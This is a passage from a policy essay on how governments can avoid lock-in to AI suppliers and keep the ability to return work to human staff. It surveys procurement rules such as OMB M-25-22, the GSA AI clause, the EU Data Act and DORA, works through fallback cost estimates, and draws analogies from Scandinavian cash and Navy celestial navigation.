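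That calculation leaves out the time employees lose to the new software. The €15 million saving is €500 for each of the 30,000 workplaces. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state €50, the saving disappears once the average employee loses ten hours a year, or about 12 minutes a week. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time lost. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, told a local newspaper that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. Another opposition politician, Bernd Buchholz, complained in *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025) that the government had known for a year that the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program lacked some of its functions.

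In a study reported by ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026), 49% of staff rated the change to open source positively. Some of the others may not care which program they use. If most of the difficulties come from unfamiliarity, they should shrink with time, and the saving in fees will continue.

The remaining 20% of workplaces are more informative about lock-in. They still need Word or Excel because specialist applications, such as programs for handling a particular type of case, depend on them. Replacing Word there means changing the specialist application too, which may require persuading its maker. Files cause similar but smaller problems. In c't's *Schleswig-Holstein Wechsel von Microsoft zu Open Source* (2025), an official said LibreOffice had trouble with some documents in which other software had embedded objects incorrectly, but that working with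 Microsoft Office users was generally quite manageable.

Replacing Windows is taking longer. According to Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows*, the original plan was to move about 25,000 computers to the open-source system Linux by the end of 2026. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that just over 200 employees had switched in the State Chancellery, the head of government's office, which was leading the switch. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that the goal has meanwhile grown to 60,000 computers.

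taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026) reports that neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move more than 50,000 employees to open-source systems. If both states ask the maker of a specialist application to stop relying on Word, the maker has more reason to agree than if only one did.

### Did interoperability help?

| | Who controls the standard | What the government could replace | What people could do without the system |
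|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | A body run by several governments | Databases, and the card's cryptography | Show the card in person |
| Denmark | Parliament and ministries | The debt-collection system, over several years | Get post on paper, if exempt |
| Jharkhand | A national agency | Fingerprint readers, but not Aadhaar | Get rations if the dealer allowed an exception |
| Massachusetts | Standards bodies | Little, since agencies kept Microsoft Office | Do the same work |
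| Schleswig-Holstein | Standards bodies | Most office software, but little of Windows so far | Do the same work |

Where agencies had interoperable systems, which EU law now promotes, suppliers were easier to replace, but only for the parts on either side of the shared interface. An Estonian register can change its database because other bodies connect only to its gateway. Schleswig-Holstein struggles to replace Word where a specialist application connects to it directly instead of through a neutral interface. In India's Aadhaar identity system, many companies can make the fingerprint readers and many public programmes can use the same identity check, but the central database becomes harder to replace as more services depend on it.

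Common standards did little to preserve a way of providing services by hand. X-Road helps officials find records quickly, but it doesn't provide anyone to read them if the network fails. In Jharkhand, the connection to Aadhaar made things worse for some families, since a mistake in one database could now leave them without food. Where people could still act without the system, a rule allowed it. Danish public bodies must send exempt residents paper letters, Estonian officials could accept a suspended card as proof of identity, and officials in Andhra Pradesh could pay people who had no card. The rule also has to suit the people who apply it, as the ration dealers show.

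A handful of cases can't settle how interoperability affects human fallbacks, particularly when the cases differ so much in wealth, size and purpose. A rich country can probably afford both good data exchange and a decent paper service, so the two might appear together without either causing the other. But Jharkhand had interoperability without much of a human fallback, so the first doesn't guarantee the second.

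### Where AI has come in

Governments have since added AI to several of these systems. Estonia has developed Bürokratt, a network of chatbots that people can ask about public services. Denmark's benefits agency uses algorithms to choose which cases its staff investigate for fraud. Schleswig-Holstein is combining its open-source programme with AI in the administration, according to Euronews' *Schleswig-Holstein* (2026). Open-source office software may make it easier for the state to connect a different AI model later, but it won't keep people trained to do the work the model takes over.

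India's addition of AI affects the human route most directly. In 2023 the Aadhaar agency introduced an AI check to detect whether a fingerprint comes from a live finger or a copy. The check should stop some fraud, but it also gives the system another way to reject a genuine customer. A labourer with worn fingertips who fails the check needs a dealer who is allowed to hand over the grain anyway and won't lose money for it, just as a customer does when the shop loses its internet connection.

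## What do procurement rules and laws require about exit?

Governments have written far more rules about leaving a supplier than about returning work to people. By December 2026, American agencies had to put terms against lock-in into their AI contracts, and EU law gave customers a right to change cloud provider. Other laws give people a right to a human decision or in-person service, and Danish law requires officials to send paper letters to people who can't use a digital mailbox. But such laws rarely require an office to keep enough staff to do the work without AI.

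### American rules for buying AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda directing federal agencies on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

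Under OMB memo M-25-22, contracts must include terms that reduce the risk that changing supplier becomes "cost-prohibitive". Each agency chooses the terms, which might require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, or give the agency rights to code written under the contract. Agencies must also be able to test the AI system on data that the supplier can't see, which would help them compare it with a rival's. But they don't have to rehearse leaving a supplier, and the memo's advice on handing over data applies only once an agency has decided not to extend the contract, when the supplier has little reason to help.

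Under the memo, agencies should decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system, such as rising costs. It doesn't cover who would do the work afterwards. It also excludes intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that merely include some AI, so it didn't apply to the classified networks from which the Pentagon removed Claude. The memo contains no penalties, and agencies largely monitor their own compliance.

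The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, has gone into more detail. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to let agencies export all their data, including conversation histories, in an open format. The export had to include the schema and be complete enough for another system to rebuild the records. A supplier to the benefits office would have had to hand over a code like HC-17 along with its meaning, which would help both clerks and a rival's software. Industry objected to these terms, and in July the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, was still asking GSA to revise the portability requirements in its second draft.

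GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and the model handles government data. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November.

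Several of the final terms affect exit. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for business buyers, describes one about retired models. Before replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. If another company supplies the model, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to arrange access.

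Thirty days is short for a large user. In the earlier example, a national ministry needed 12,000 hours to test a new model in 300 workflows. A full-time employee works about 170 hours in 30 days, so the ministry would need about 70 testers to finish in that time. An agency that already had automated tests would need far fewer.

Another term requires the contractor to delete the government's data at the end of a contract, along with anything it customised for the government, including fine-tuned weights and embeddings, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but an agency that forgets to export its material first could lose it.

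*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can suspend its use of a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor must help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. An agency that spent $800,000 removing a system bought under a $2 million order could recover at most $500,000.

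For AI agents, the contractor must also supply a summary of the agent's steps and sources, to the extent that the system records them. A caseworker who took over a half-finished claim could use the summary to see what the agent had done, but the clause doesn't require agencies to have a caseworker who can take over.

An older US law requires major weapons programmes approved since 2019 to use a modular open systems approach where practicable. The approach divides a system into components with standard interfaces, so that the military can replace a radar, say, without redesigning the aircraft. In January 2025 Congress's audit office reported that 14 of the 20 programmes it had examined were using the approach at least to some extent. Others said they weren't because the design work took extra money and time. Because the law covers weapons, it applies to few offices that use AI.

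*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some contracts run for ten years or more, and states often adopt terms that another state has negotiated, so one state's weak terms can end up binding many others. The analysis didn't count exit terms, but the large share of boilerplate suggests there are few.

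### European rules on changing provider

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers "data processing services", which means cloud computing and probably includes most hosted AI models. Changing provider works roughly like this:

1. The customer gives notice. The contract can't require more than two months.
2. The provider has 30 days to help complete the move while keeping the service running. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months.
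3. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data, after which the provider must erase it.

Providers may charge for switching until 12 January 2027, but only enough to recover their costs. After that they may not charge for switching, although they can still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

The customer can take its inputs, outputs and related metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. The benefits office could take its case files and probably its conversation logs, but probably not a version of the supplier's model fine-tuned on the office's decisions. Services that are mostly custom-built for one customer are exempt from many of these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed wider exemptions for custom-made services and smaller providers.

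National authorities enforce the Act, and each country sets its own penalties. No fines under the switching rules seem to be public. The law may have worked anyway, since in early 2024, almost three years before the deadline, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped charging departing customers to move their data out.

Those fees were rarely the main obstacle to moving text. The ministry's 200 million documents would take up about 800 gigabytes as plain text. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price, moving them would cost about $72. Scanned pages might take a hundred times the space, but moving them would still cost less than $10,000. Testing the new model would cost $600,000, and the Act leaves that testing to the customer. The rights to data and to a fixed timetable are therefore worth more to the ministry than free transfers.

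Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU face a stricter rule, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must identify alternatives and have a documented exit plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

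Of the supplier rules discussed here, only DORA requires a test of exit. But its requirement that exit plans be "sufficiently" tested is vague, and it lets firms scale their efforts to their size and risk, so a small bank may be able to satisfy its supervisor with a meeting in which managers talk through the plan. A plan to bring the service in-house also doesn't have to give the work to people. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could plan to run an open model on its own servers.

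In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology providers as critical to the financial system, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The supervisors can inspect these providers and impose periodic penalties on those that don't cooperate. No financial firm appears to have received a public fine for lacking an exit plan.

The Interoperable Europe Act is milder, with no fines and no required exit plan. Since January 2025, public bodies have had to assess how new binding requirements concerning digital public services that cross EU borders would affect interoperability, and publish the result. They must also generally share software that supports such services with other public bodies that ask for it. The Act could still be useful because it makes officials examine a data format before others have to adopt it, which nobody in the benefits office was ever prompted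 to do. But the assessment requires officials to ask only whether systems can exchange the data, not whether a clerk could read it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must be portable | Must anyone test a move to another supplier? | What it requires for a return to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-22 | Most federal agencies | Data and models, on terms the agency chooses | No | Nothing |
| GSA's clause | Contractors that sell language models to the government | All government data, in the March draft | No, but agencies can try a successor model | Nothing, though records of an agent's steps may help |
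| Modular open systems | Major US weapons programmes | Components | No | Nothing |
| Data Act | Cloud providers | The customer's inputs, outputs and metadata | No | Nothing |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Services and data behind critical functions | Yes | Nothing specific, though a plan could include people |
| Interoperable Europe Act | Public bodies in the EU | Nothing directly | No | Nothing |

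These laws were written to promote competition between suppliers or to protect against a supplier's collapse, so the last column doesn't really show a failure. An office could comply with all of them and still be unable to process a claim by hand.

### Rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

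Courts have given this right some force. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's dismissals of drivers were automated decisions because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatic credit score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore cover a benefits office where the agent proposes a decision and a clerk always clicks "approve".

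In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that companies could use automated decisions even where a person could have made them. If the proposal becomes law, companies will have less reason to keep staff who can make those decisions.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. An authority that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission has proposed delaying them for such systems until as late as December 2027.

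In the United States, M-25-21 sets similar conditions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these conditions or stop using the system. They must provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who appeal. The 2024 memo that it replaced went further by requiring agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. With an opt-out, clerks keep deciding ordinary cases from the beginning instead of only reviewing appeals after the AI has decided.

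Other laws guarantee access without a computer. Schleswig-Holstein's constitution promises access to authorities and courts in person, in writing and electronically, and forbids disadvantaging anyone for the route they choose. Spanish law lets individuals choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically, though some groups must. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it offered help and, for those who still couldn't manage, another way to apply.

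These laws protect people who would otherwise be shut out, but they mostly govern how a request arrives. An office can accept a letter at the counter, scan it and pass it to an AI agent. The claimant has then used an offline service, but the office is no better able to work without AI.

### Why review is not the same as capacity

The benefits office could have enough caseworkers to review contested decisions but far too few to replace its AI. Suppose the AI decides 5,000 cases a day and 1% of claimants ask for a human review. At 90 minutes each, those 50 reviews take 75 hours, which requires 13 caseworkers spending six hours a day on cases. The office has 20, so it can give everyone who asks a careful review and win praise from its regulator. If the AI stopped, the same 20 people could clear only 80 of the 5,000 daily cases.

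Too many requests could also keep the right to review from meeting its own standard. If 2% of claimants asked for a review, the office would need 25 caseworkers, so its existing 20 would have to hurry or let a queue build up. Hurried reviewers tend to accept the AI's answer, which is the symbolic involvement the Dutch court rejected. Claimants' agents could push the rate well above 2% by requesting a review of every refusal.

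Reviewing also gives staff limited practice. Reviewers see mainly disputed cases and start with a completed record and a proposed answer, whereas processing an ordinary claim requires gathering the evidence and deciding what is missing. Someone who has reviewed appeals for ten years may be excellent at finding errors but slow at the rest of the work.

Still, review rights do some good as a fallback, because they force an office to keep some people who understand the rules and could train others. They also give the office a reason to keep records readable, since a reviewer can't check a code that nobody can interpret. To achieve more than this, a law would have to set a number, such as the share of claims an office must be able to process by hand within a week, and none of the rules above does so.

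### Cheap introductory offers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI for $1 for a year, and Google soon asked for 47 cents. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares these deals with Microsoft's offer of a "free" security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and concludes that "there's no such thing as a free lunch". The worry is that suppliers sell cheaply at first and recover the money once customers can't easily leave, as Farrell and Klemperer described.

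Whether an agency should accept a free year depends on its switching cost. Suppose the free year is worth 400,000 and switching afterwards would cost 1 million. At a discount rate of 5%, the supplier can then charge about 50,000 a year more than its rivals without losing the agency. That premium has a present value of about 1 million, which is more than the free year was worth. If good export terms had cut the switching cost to 300,000, the supplier could charge only about 15,000 a year extra, with a present value of 300,000, and the agency would gain overall.

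So a government can reasonably take the discount if it settles the exit terms first. OMB also suggests favouring suppliers that avoid exclusive discounts and minimum spending requirements. Several rivals made similar offers, so an agency can try more than one and avoid building everything around the cheapest. None of this protects an agency that uses the free year to stop replacing clerks who leave. It can move to a rival when the price rises, but it will still have to pay for AI.

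### Who would manage the exit?

A right to export data does little to help an agency if nobody there can check the export. Mullins (2026) argues in *From Customer to Hostage* that the US government has become "cripplingly reliant" on vendors because it treats technology like office furniture, something it can buy without in-house expertise. In 2004 the Air Force hired Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation to help transform its logistics software. It cancelled the programme eight years later, after spending a billion dollars. The Institute for Defense Analyses investigated the failure and traced it above all to people who had "insufficient expertise in what they were buying".

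Mullins adds that business has learned this lesson better than government. A 2007 McKinsey study found that the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outside IT. The finding is suggestive, but well-run banks might have both better results and better technical staff without one causing the other.

The Air Force investigation concluded that possibly nobody in the world knew how long the project would take or what it would cost, so more in-house engineers wouldn't necessarily have saved it, though they might have noticed sooner that it was failing. The case for keeping in-house engineers seems stronger for AI, because M-25-22 and GSA's clause both give agencies rights to test, and only people who know the agency's work can judge whether the AI's answers are right. However, an agency could hire excellent engineers to manage its suppliers and still have no caseworkers.

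### Do portability duties favour large suppliers?

Industry groups object that such rules cost too much. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the requirements and warned that compliance could be disproportionately burdensome. The burden would probably be heaviest for small firms. If complying costs 100,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a supplier that earns 2 million and 0.01% for one that earns 1 billion. Small suppliers may drop out, which would leave agencies with fewer alternatives when they leave a large supplier.

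The Business Software Alliance made a related objection to government ownership of customised software, warning that suppliers might build separate products for the government and update them less often. It prefers the usual commercial arrangement, in which the supplier owns custom work and the customer has a licence for the length of the contract. An agency that wants to leave would then lose its licence when the contract ends, just as it needs the custom work to manage the switch.

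These criticisms apply less to data export than to the rest of the clause. The Business Software Alliance itself noted that most of the draft's requirements, "except for data portability", concerned things that only the model's original developer controls. A small firm that builds on someone else's model can export its customer's records, even if it can't say how the model was trained. The Alliance's members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, which presumably wouldn't oppose the draft so firmly if they expected to gain from it.

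Small suppliers may benefit too, since they have the most to gain when customers can leave a large rival. In October GSA signed its first direct discount agreement with a small business, according to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. GSA had already published the final clause, so the new terms evidently haven't deterred every small supplier. But this is only one contract, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation still thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

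The Commission proposes exempting small suppliers for some contracts under the Data Act. This would lower the suppliers' costs but weaken their customers' rights. Those customers may need the rights most, because small suppliers are more likely to go out of business. A cheaper compromise would be to keep the duty to export data for all suppliers and relax the paperwork for small ones.

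## Which design choices keep a way out, and what do they cost?

An office that wants more protection than the law requires has to build it into its own formats and staffing. Some design choices make it easier to change AI supplier, and others let people do the work instead of AI. Most of these choices cost least if they are made before other organisations have built on the format.

### Choices for changing supplier

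A benefits office's schema should describe the claim, using fields such as monthly rent that any supplier can work with. A field for one model's confidence score ties the office to that model. A schema that works with any supplier takes longer to agree on, because somebody has to work out which fields are about the claimant.

The office can also send every request through an adapter that it owns, so that changing suppliers means changing one program. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to the US military. But the office can then use only the features its adapter covers, and a supplier's best features may be the ones its rivals lack.

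Bright and colleagues add that contracts should specify export formats and require the supplier to help with a move. The export has to include the meaning of every code. The office should also load a complete export into another system once a year and rebuild a few claims from it, because that is the only way to know whether anything is missing.

Each version of the schema needs an end date, after which the office stops accepting it. Without one, adapters could keep an old version in use for decades, as address sharing has done for IPv4. Partners bear most of the cost, because landlords' software has to change every few years. Swift's retreat over addresses suggests that the date should be one most partners can meet.

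Finally, the office needs a reusable set of test claims, like Tursio's test questions. If half of the national ministry's $600,000 testing bill went on writing such tests, reusing them would cut the testing bill for the next move to $300,000.

Some organisations rebuild critical components with a second provider from time to time, according to *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud*, the British government's guidance for public bodies. They learn what leaving would cost, instead of relying on an estimate from the year they signed the contract. Under the guidance, business cases should also include the cost and time of leaving, calculated at the prices that apply after any discounts end.

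### Choices for returning the work to people

A neutral schema and a documented export help caseworkers only a little, so the office needs to do much more before people can take over.

An office that processes claims should keep a record that people can read and make that version the authoritative one. Suppose the readable summary describes a grandparent who stays on weekdays, while the coded field lists the grandparent as living there full time. If the coded field is authoritative, caseworkers can't trust the summary and have to decode the fields anyway. Inline XBRL largely avoids this problem by attaching its tags to the figures that people see. The office also has to store the summary when the claim arrives, because a language model can't write one later if it is no longer running. If a model does write the summaries, somebody has to check a sample of them.

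The benefit is large when the AI stops and staff deal only with urgent cases. If 5% of the 5,000 daily cases are urgent, staff have 250 to handle each day. With a summary that takes 30 minutes to work through, they need 125 hours, or 21 caseworkers at six hours a day each. With the 90-minute format, they need 375 hours, or 63 caseworkers. The office has 20, so it would have to hire one more for the 30-minute summary or 43 more for the 90-minute format. At 50,000 a year per caseworker, the longer format would cost 2.1 million a year more.

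This assumes that staff know which 250 cases are urgent. If they had to spend two minutes on each of the 5,000, the sorting alone would take 167 hours a day and occupy 28 people. Each record therefore needs an urgency flag that ordinary software can sort by. Claimants' agents would soon tick a box marked "urgent" on every claim, so the flag should depend on facts that the office can check, such as an eviction date within the next 14 days. This rule will miss some desperate families, so they will need a telephone number to call.

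The 21 caseworkers also need ordinary cases to practise on. They could process about 250 cases a day, or 5% of the total, from the readable summaries while the AI handles the rest. If the office picks these cases at random, it can also compare the caseworkers' decisions with the AI's and find out where the AI goes wrong. The office would have to pay the caseworkers' salaries, and some claimants would wait longer.

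*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a way for people to step into an AI system's work without shutting it down. A caseworker might reject a decision until new information arrives, change the result in one case, or alter a threshold for a type of future case. These interventions are temporary, and the AI then resumes. They would help the family whose rent is slightly over the limit. But Herrmann wants them to be exceptions, and argues that an organisation whose staff have to intervene constantly should replace or reconfigure the AI. A system that works well will therefore give staff little practice at intervening, so the office can't rely on interventions to replace the practice staff get from handling ordinary cases.

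Staff also have to be able to find the controls. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, blame the collision of the warship USS John S. McCain partly on touchscreens that buried the steering and throttle in menus, and partly on inadequate training. They propose physical buttons and switches that move to show what an automated system is doing, but have built only early prototypes. A benefits office has little need for moving switches, but it could put a "decide by hand" button on every case.

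For longer stoppages, the office could pay former caseworkers a retainer to come back when needed. With 60 of them, it would have 81 people, who could use readable summaries to clear 972 cases a day, nearly a fifth of the total.

The office would also have to switch the AI off occasionally to test whether these measures work. It could start with a tenth of the day's cases, or 500. If the 20 existing caseworkers cleared only 80 of them, the AI could handle the other 420 in less than half a day, given the spare capacity of 1,000 cases a day assumed earlier. The bank and the ministry should take part, because a test inside one office won't reveal whether they reject anything a person sends.

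With invented but plausible prices, the whole fallback might cost this much:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Readable summaries and an up-to-date list of codes | 250,000 |
| Urgency flag | 50,000 |
| 21 caseworkers | 1,050,000 |
| Counter and telephone line | 200,000 |
| Retainers and refresher training for 60 former caseworkers | 300,000 |
| Exercises | 150,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 |

The caseworkers account for more than half of this, and the office may have to employ some of them anyway to review contested decisions.

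### Is it worth 2 million a year?

Suppose a forced exit, in which the office has to do without AI for months or permanently, would cost 60 million with no fallback and 15 million with one. The fallback then saves 45 million each time the office needs it. If the yearly chance of a forced exit is *p*, the fallback pays for itself when

*p* × 45 million > 2 million

The break-even point is a 4.4% chance of a forced exit each year, or about one every 22 years. A manager can't estimate that chance precisely, but only has to judge whether it is above or below 4.4%. An office that could move to a rival's model within a week might reasonably judge that its chance is below 4.4%.

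The answer also depends on whose losses count. If evicted families and unpaid landlords would bear 25 million of the 45 million, the fallback would save the benefits office only 20 million, and the office's break-even point would be 10%. Between 4.4% and 10%, the town as a whole would gain from the fallback but the office would have no financial reason to buy it, so the ministry would have to pay for it or make it compulsory.

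The office can buy just the summaries and the flag instead of the whole package. Together they cost 300,000 a year and let roughly the existing staff handle the urgent cases. They would be worth buying even if trouble were much less likely.

### The value of waiting

The office can use the same numbers to decide when to close an existing manual route. Suppose it has just adopted AI, and there is a 20% chance that a serious fault will force it to abandon the system in the first year. For simplicity, assume that if no such fault occurs that year, the AI will always be reliable afterwards.

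Closing the manual route now would save 2 million a year if all goes well, which is worth 40 million at a discount rate of 5%. If the AI fails, the office saves 2 million in the first year and then pays an extra 45 million to exit. The expected gain is about 24 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the closure.

But the office could also wait a year and close the route only if the AI has proved reliable. The average gain would then be about 30 million, because waiting costs a year's savings but avoids the one very expensive outcome. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value. A step that is hard to undo is worth taking now only if that is better than both never taking it and taking it later, with more information.

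The office still gets the benefits of AI while it waits, because it uses the AI throughout and only postpones closing the old route. But waiting is worth the 2 million only if the office learns something, and a year of normal operation may reveal nothing about rare faults. The office could also repeat the argument for waiting every year and never close the old route, so it should decide in advance what evidence would be enough to close it.

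The most useful evidence may arrive too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it became known as Collingridge's dilemma.

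In its first month, the benefits office can add a readable summary to its schema in an afternoon, but it has no reason to think it needs one. Five years later, an outage makes the need obvious. By then other organisations use the schema too, and any change has to go through a committee.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He preferred decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, which is roughly what an end date or a readable record allows. The dilemma can be overstated, though. Southern railways changed their gauge in two days after using the old one for decades, and some harms are foreseeable from the start, such as those caused when a computer system stops working.

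### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Several countries and organisations have kept or restored an old method as a fallback. These examples don't involve AI, but they show what a fallback needs once hardly anyone uses it.

A little under ten years ago, two-thirds of Sweden's retailers expected to stop accepting cash by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). Parliament has since passed a law requiring food shops and chemists with staffed tills to accept cash from 1 July 2026, with some exceptions, according to Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The law aims to let people pay during a crisis or cyberattack, and to help those who can't pay digitally.

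The duty is weak because shops can refuse cash if handling it endangers their staff or threatens the survival of the business, and the law includes no supervision or penalties. The supermarket chain Coop, which has 800 shops, supports cash as a backup but will keep one shop cash-free after repeated robberies. The grocery trade complains mainly about the cost. Health centres don't have to take cash, so a few kinds of business may pay for a system that protects everyone.

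Cash also depends on a supply chain. In 2025 Bankomat, the company that runs cash machines for Sweden's banks, took over its own cash deliveries from a contractor. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). The banks still met the legal requirement that 99.7% of the population live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash.

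The banks met the target largely because the count includes supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw cash, and only if the till holds enough. The target also measures distance, not capacity, so banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities without breaching it. A rule that every town must have a counter for benefit claims could fail in the same way, because a counter with one clerk would satisfy it.

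Sweden has also made card payments work without a data connection, for up to seven days. Riksbank's *Offline payments* sets out the steps:

1. The customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN.
2. The chip approves the purchase itself, up to a certain amount, without contacting the bank.
3. The terminal stores the payment and sends it on when the connection returns.

Offline card payments are a fallback to simpler technology and need no extra staff. They cover essentials such as food, medicine and fuel. Banks can't make their usual checks on these payments, so they presumably accept some losses. Seven large card issuers had joined when the scheme began in July 2026, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), so it is too new to have much of a record. A benefits office could do something similar by letting rule-based software renew existing payments for a few weeks.

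Norway never went as far as Sweden, but cash has made up only about 3% of payments in shops and between individuals since 2020. In 2024, Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash (Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash* gives the wording). Norges Bank, the central bank, doesn't think digital backups are good enough yet to replace cash.

About 1,450 grocery shops in Norway let customers withdraw cash at the till, and now provide a substantial part of the country's cash services. But Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) warns that these withdrawals stop working when the national card system switches to its own backup. People would lose a major source of cash just when they wanted more of it. The benefits office would have the same weakness if its caseworkers could log in only through the AI supplier's software.

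Both central banks worry that fallbacks will fail if people don't use them. Norges Bank advises people to insert their cards and enter their PINs regularly, because this updates the chip and adds any new emergency functions. It also wants shop staff to rehearse their plans. Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* reports that Erik Thedéen, governor of Sweden's Riksbank, urged the public to use cash and physical cards regularly. The Riksbank suggests that each adult keep about 1,000 kronor in cash.

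### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy let celestial navigation, its fallback for satellite navigation (GPS), decay and then had to rebuild it. Navigators use a sextant to measure the height of the sun and stars above the horizon, then work out the ship's position from those measurements. This is slower and less precise than GPS, but it locates a ship to within about 1.5 miles, according to Defense One (2015).

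The skill disappeared in stages. In the mid-1990s the Navy stopped checking it in ship inspections and dropped it from the exams for quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation. University training programmes for officers stopped teaching it in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. Both teaching changes came years after a 1997 military exercise revealed serious cyber vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* cites that exercise in arguing for manual methods.

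According to Ocean Navigator, the Navy restored celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed it in 2015. Hostile interference with satellite navigation was one reason, but Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, considered ordinary electrical and satellite faults more likely. Academy students at first got only three hours of the training in class.

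By then few people in the Navy could teach celestial navigation. Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* reports that only one quartermaster on that large ship, with more than 25 years' service, had learned it in a normal classroom. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* quotes an officer on another ship who admitted to being "pretty rusty" and turned to visiting cadets from the Merchant Marine Academy. The academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching the subject, so it could help the Navy rebuild its programme. Recovery might have taken much longer if every school had dropped the subject at once. A ministry could likewise pay one town to keep processing claims by hand and to train the others.

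In February 2022, the USS Essex sailed from Hawaii to California with the electronic navigation on its bridge switched off. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) describes how the crew plotted their position on paper charts and arrived off San Diego after five days and more than 1,800 nautical miles.

As a safeguard during the captain's exercise, sailors elsewhere on the ship tracked its position by GPS and watched for any drift of ten nautical miles or more, without telling the bridge team the ship's position (DVIDS, the US military's media service). The benefits office could similarly keep the AI processing claims out of the caseworkers' sight during an exercise, and a supervisor could step in if the caseworkers were about to miss an eviction. Afterwards, the office could compare the AI's decision on each claim with the caseworkers' decision.

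One successful voyage doesn't show that the whole fleet could use celestial navigation. An article extract reproduced by the Libertarian Institute says that many navigators don't practise regularly, although Navy rules have required ships to do so daily since 2015. Cloud can also make the method temporarily unusable. DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* describes how cloud forced the crew to estimate their position from speed and course.

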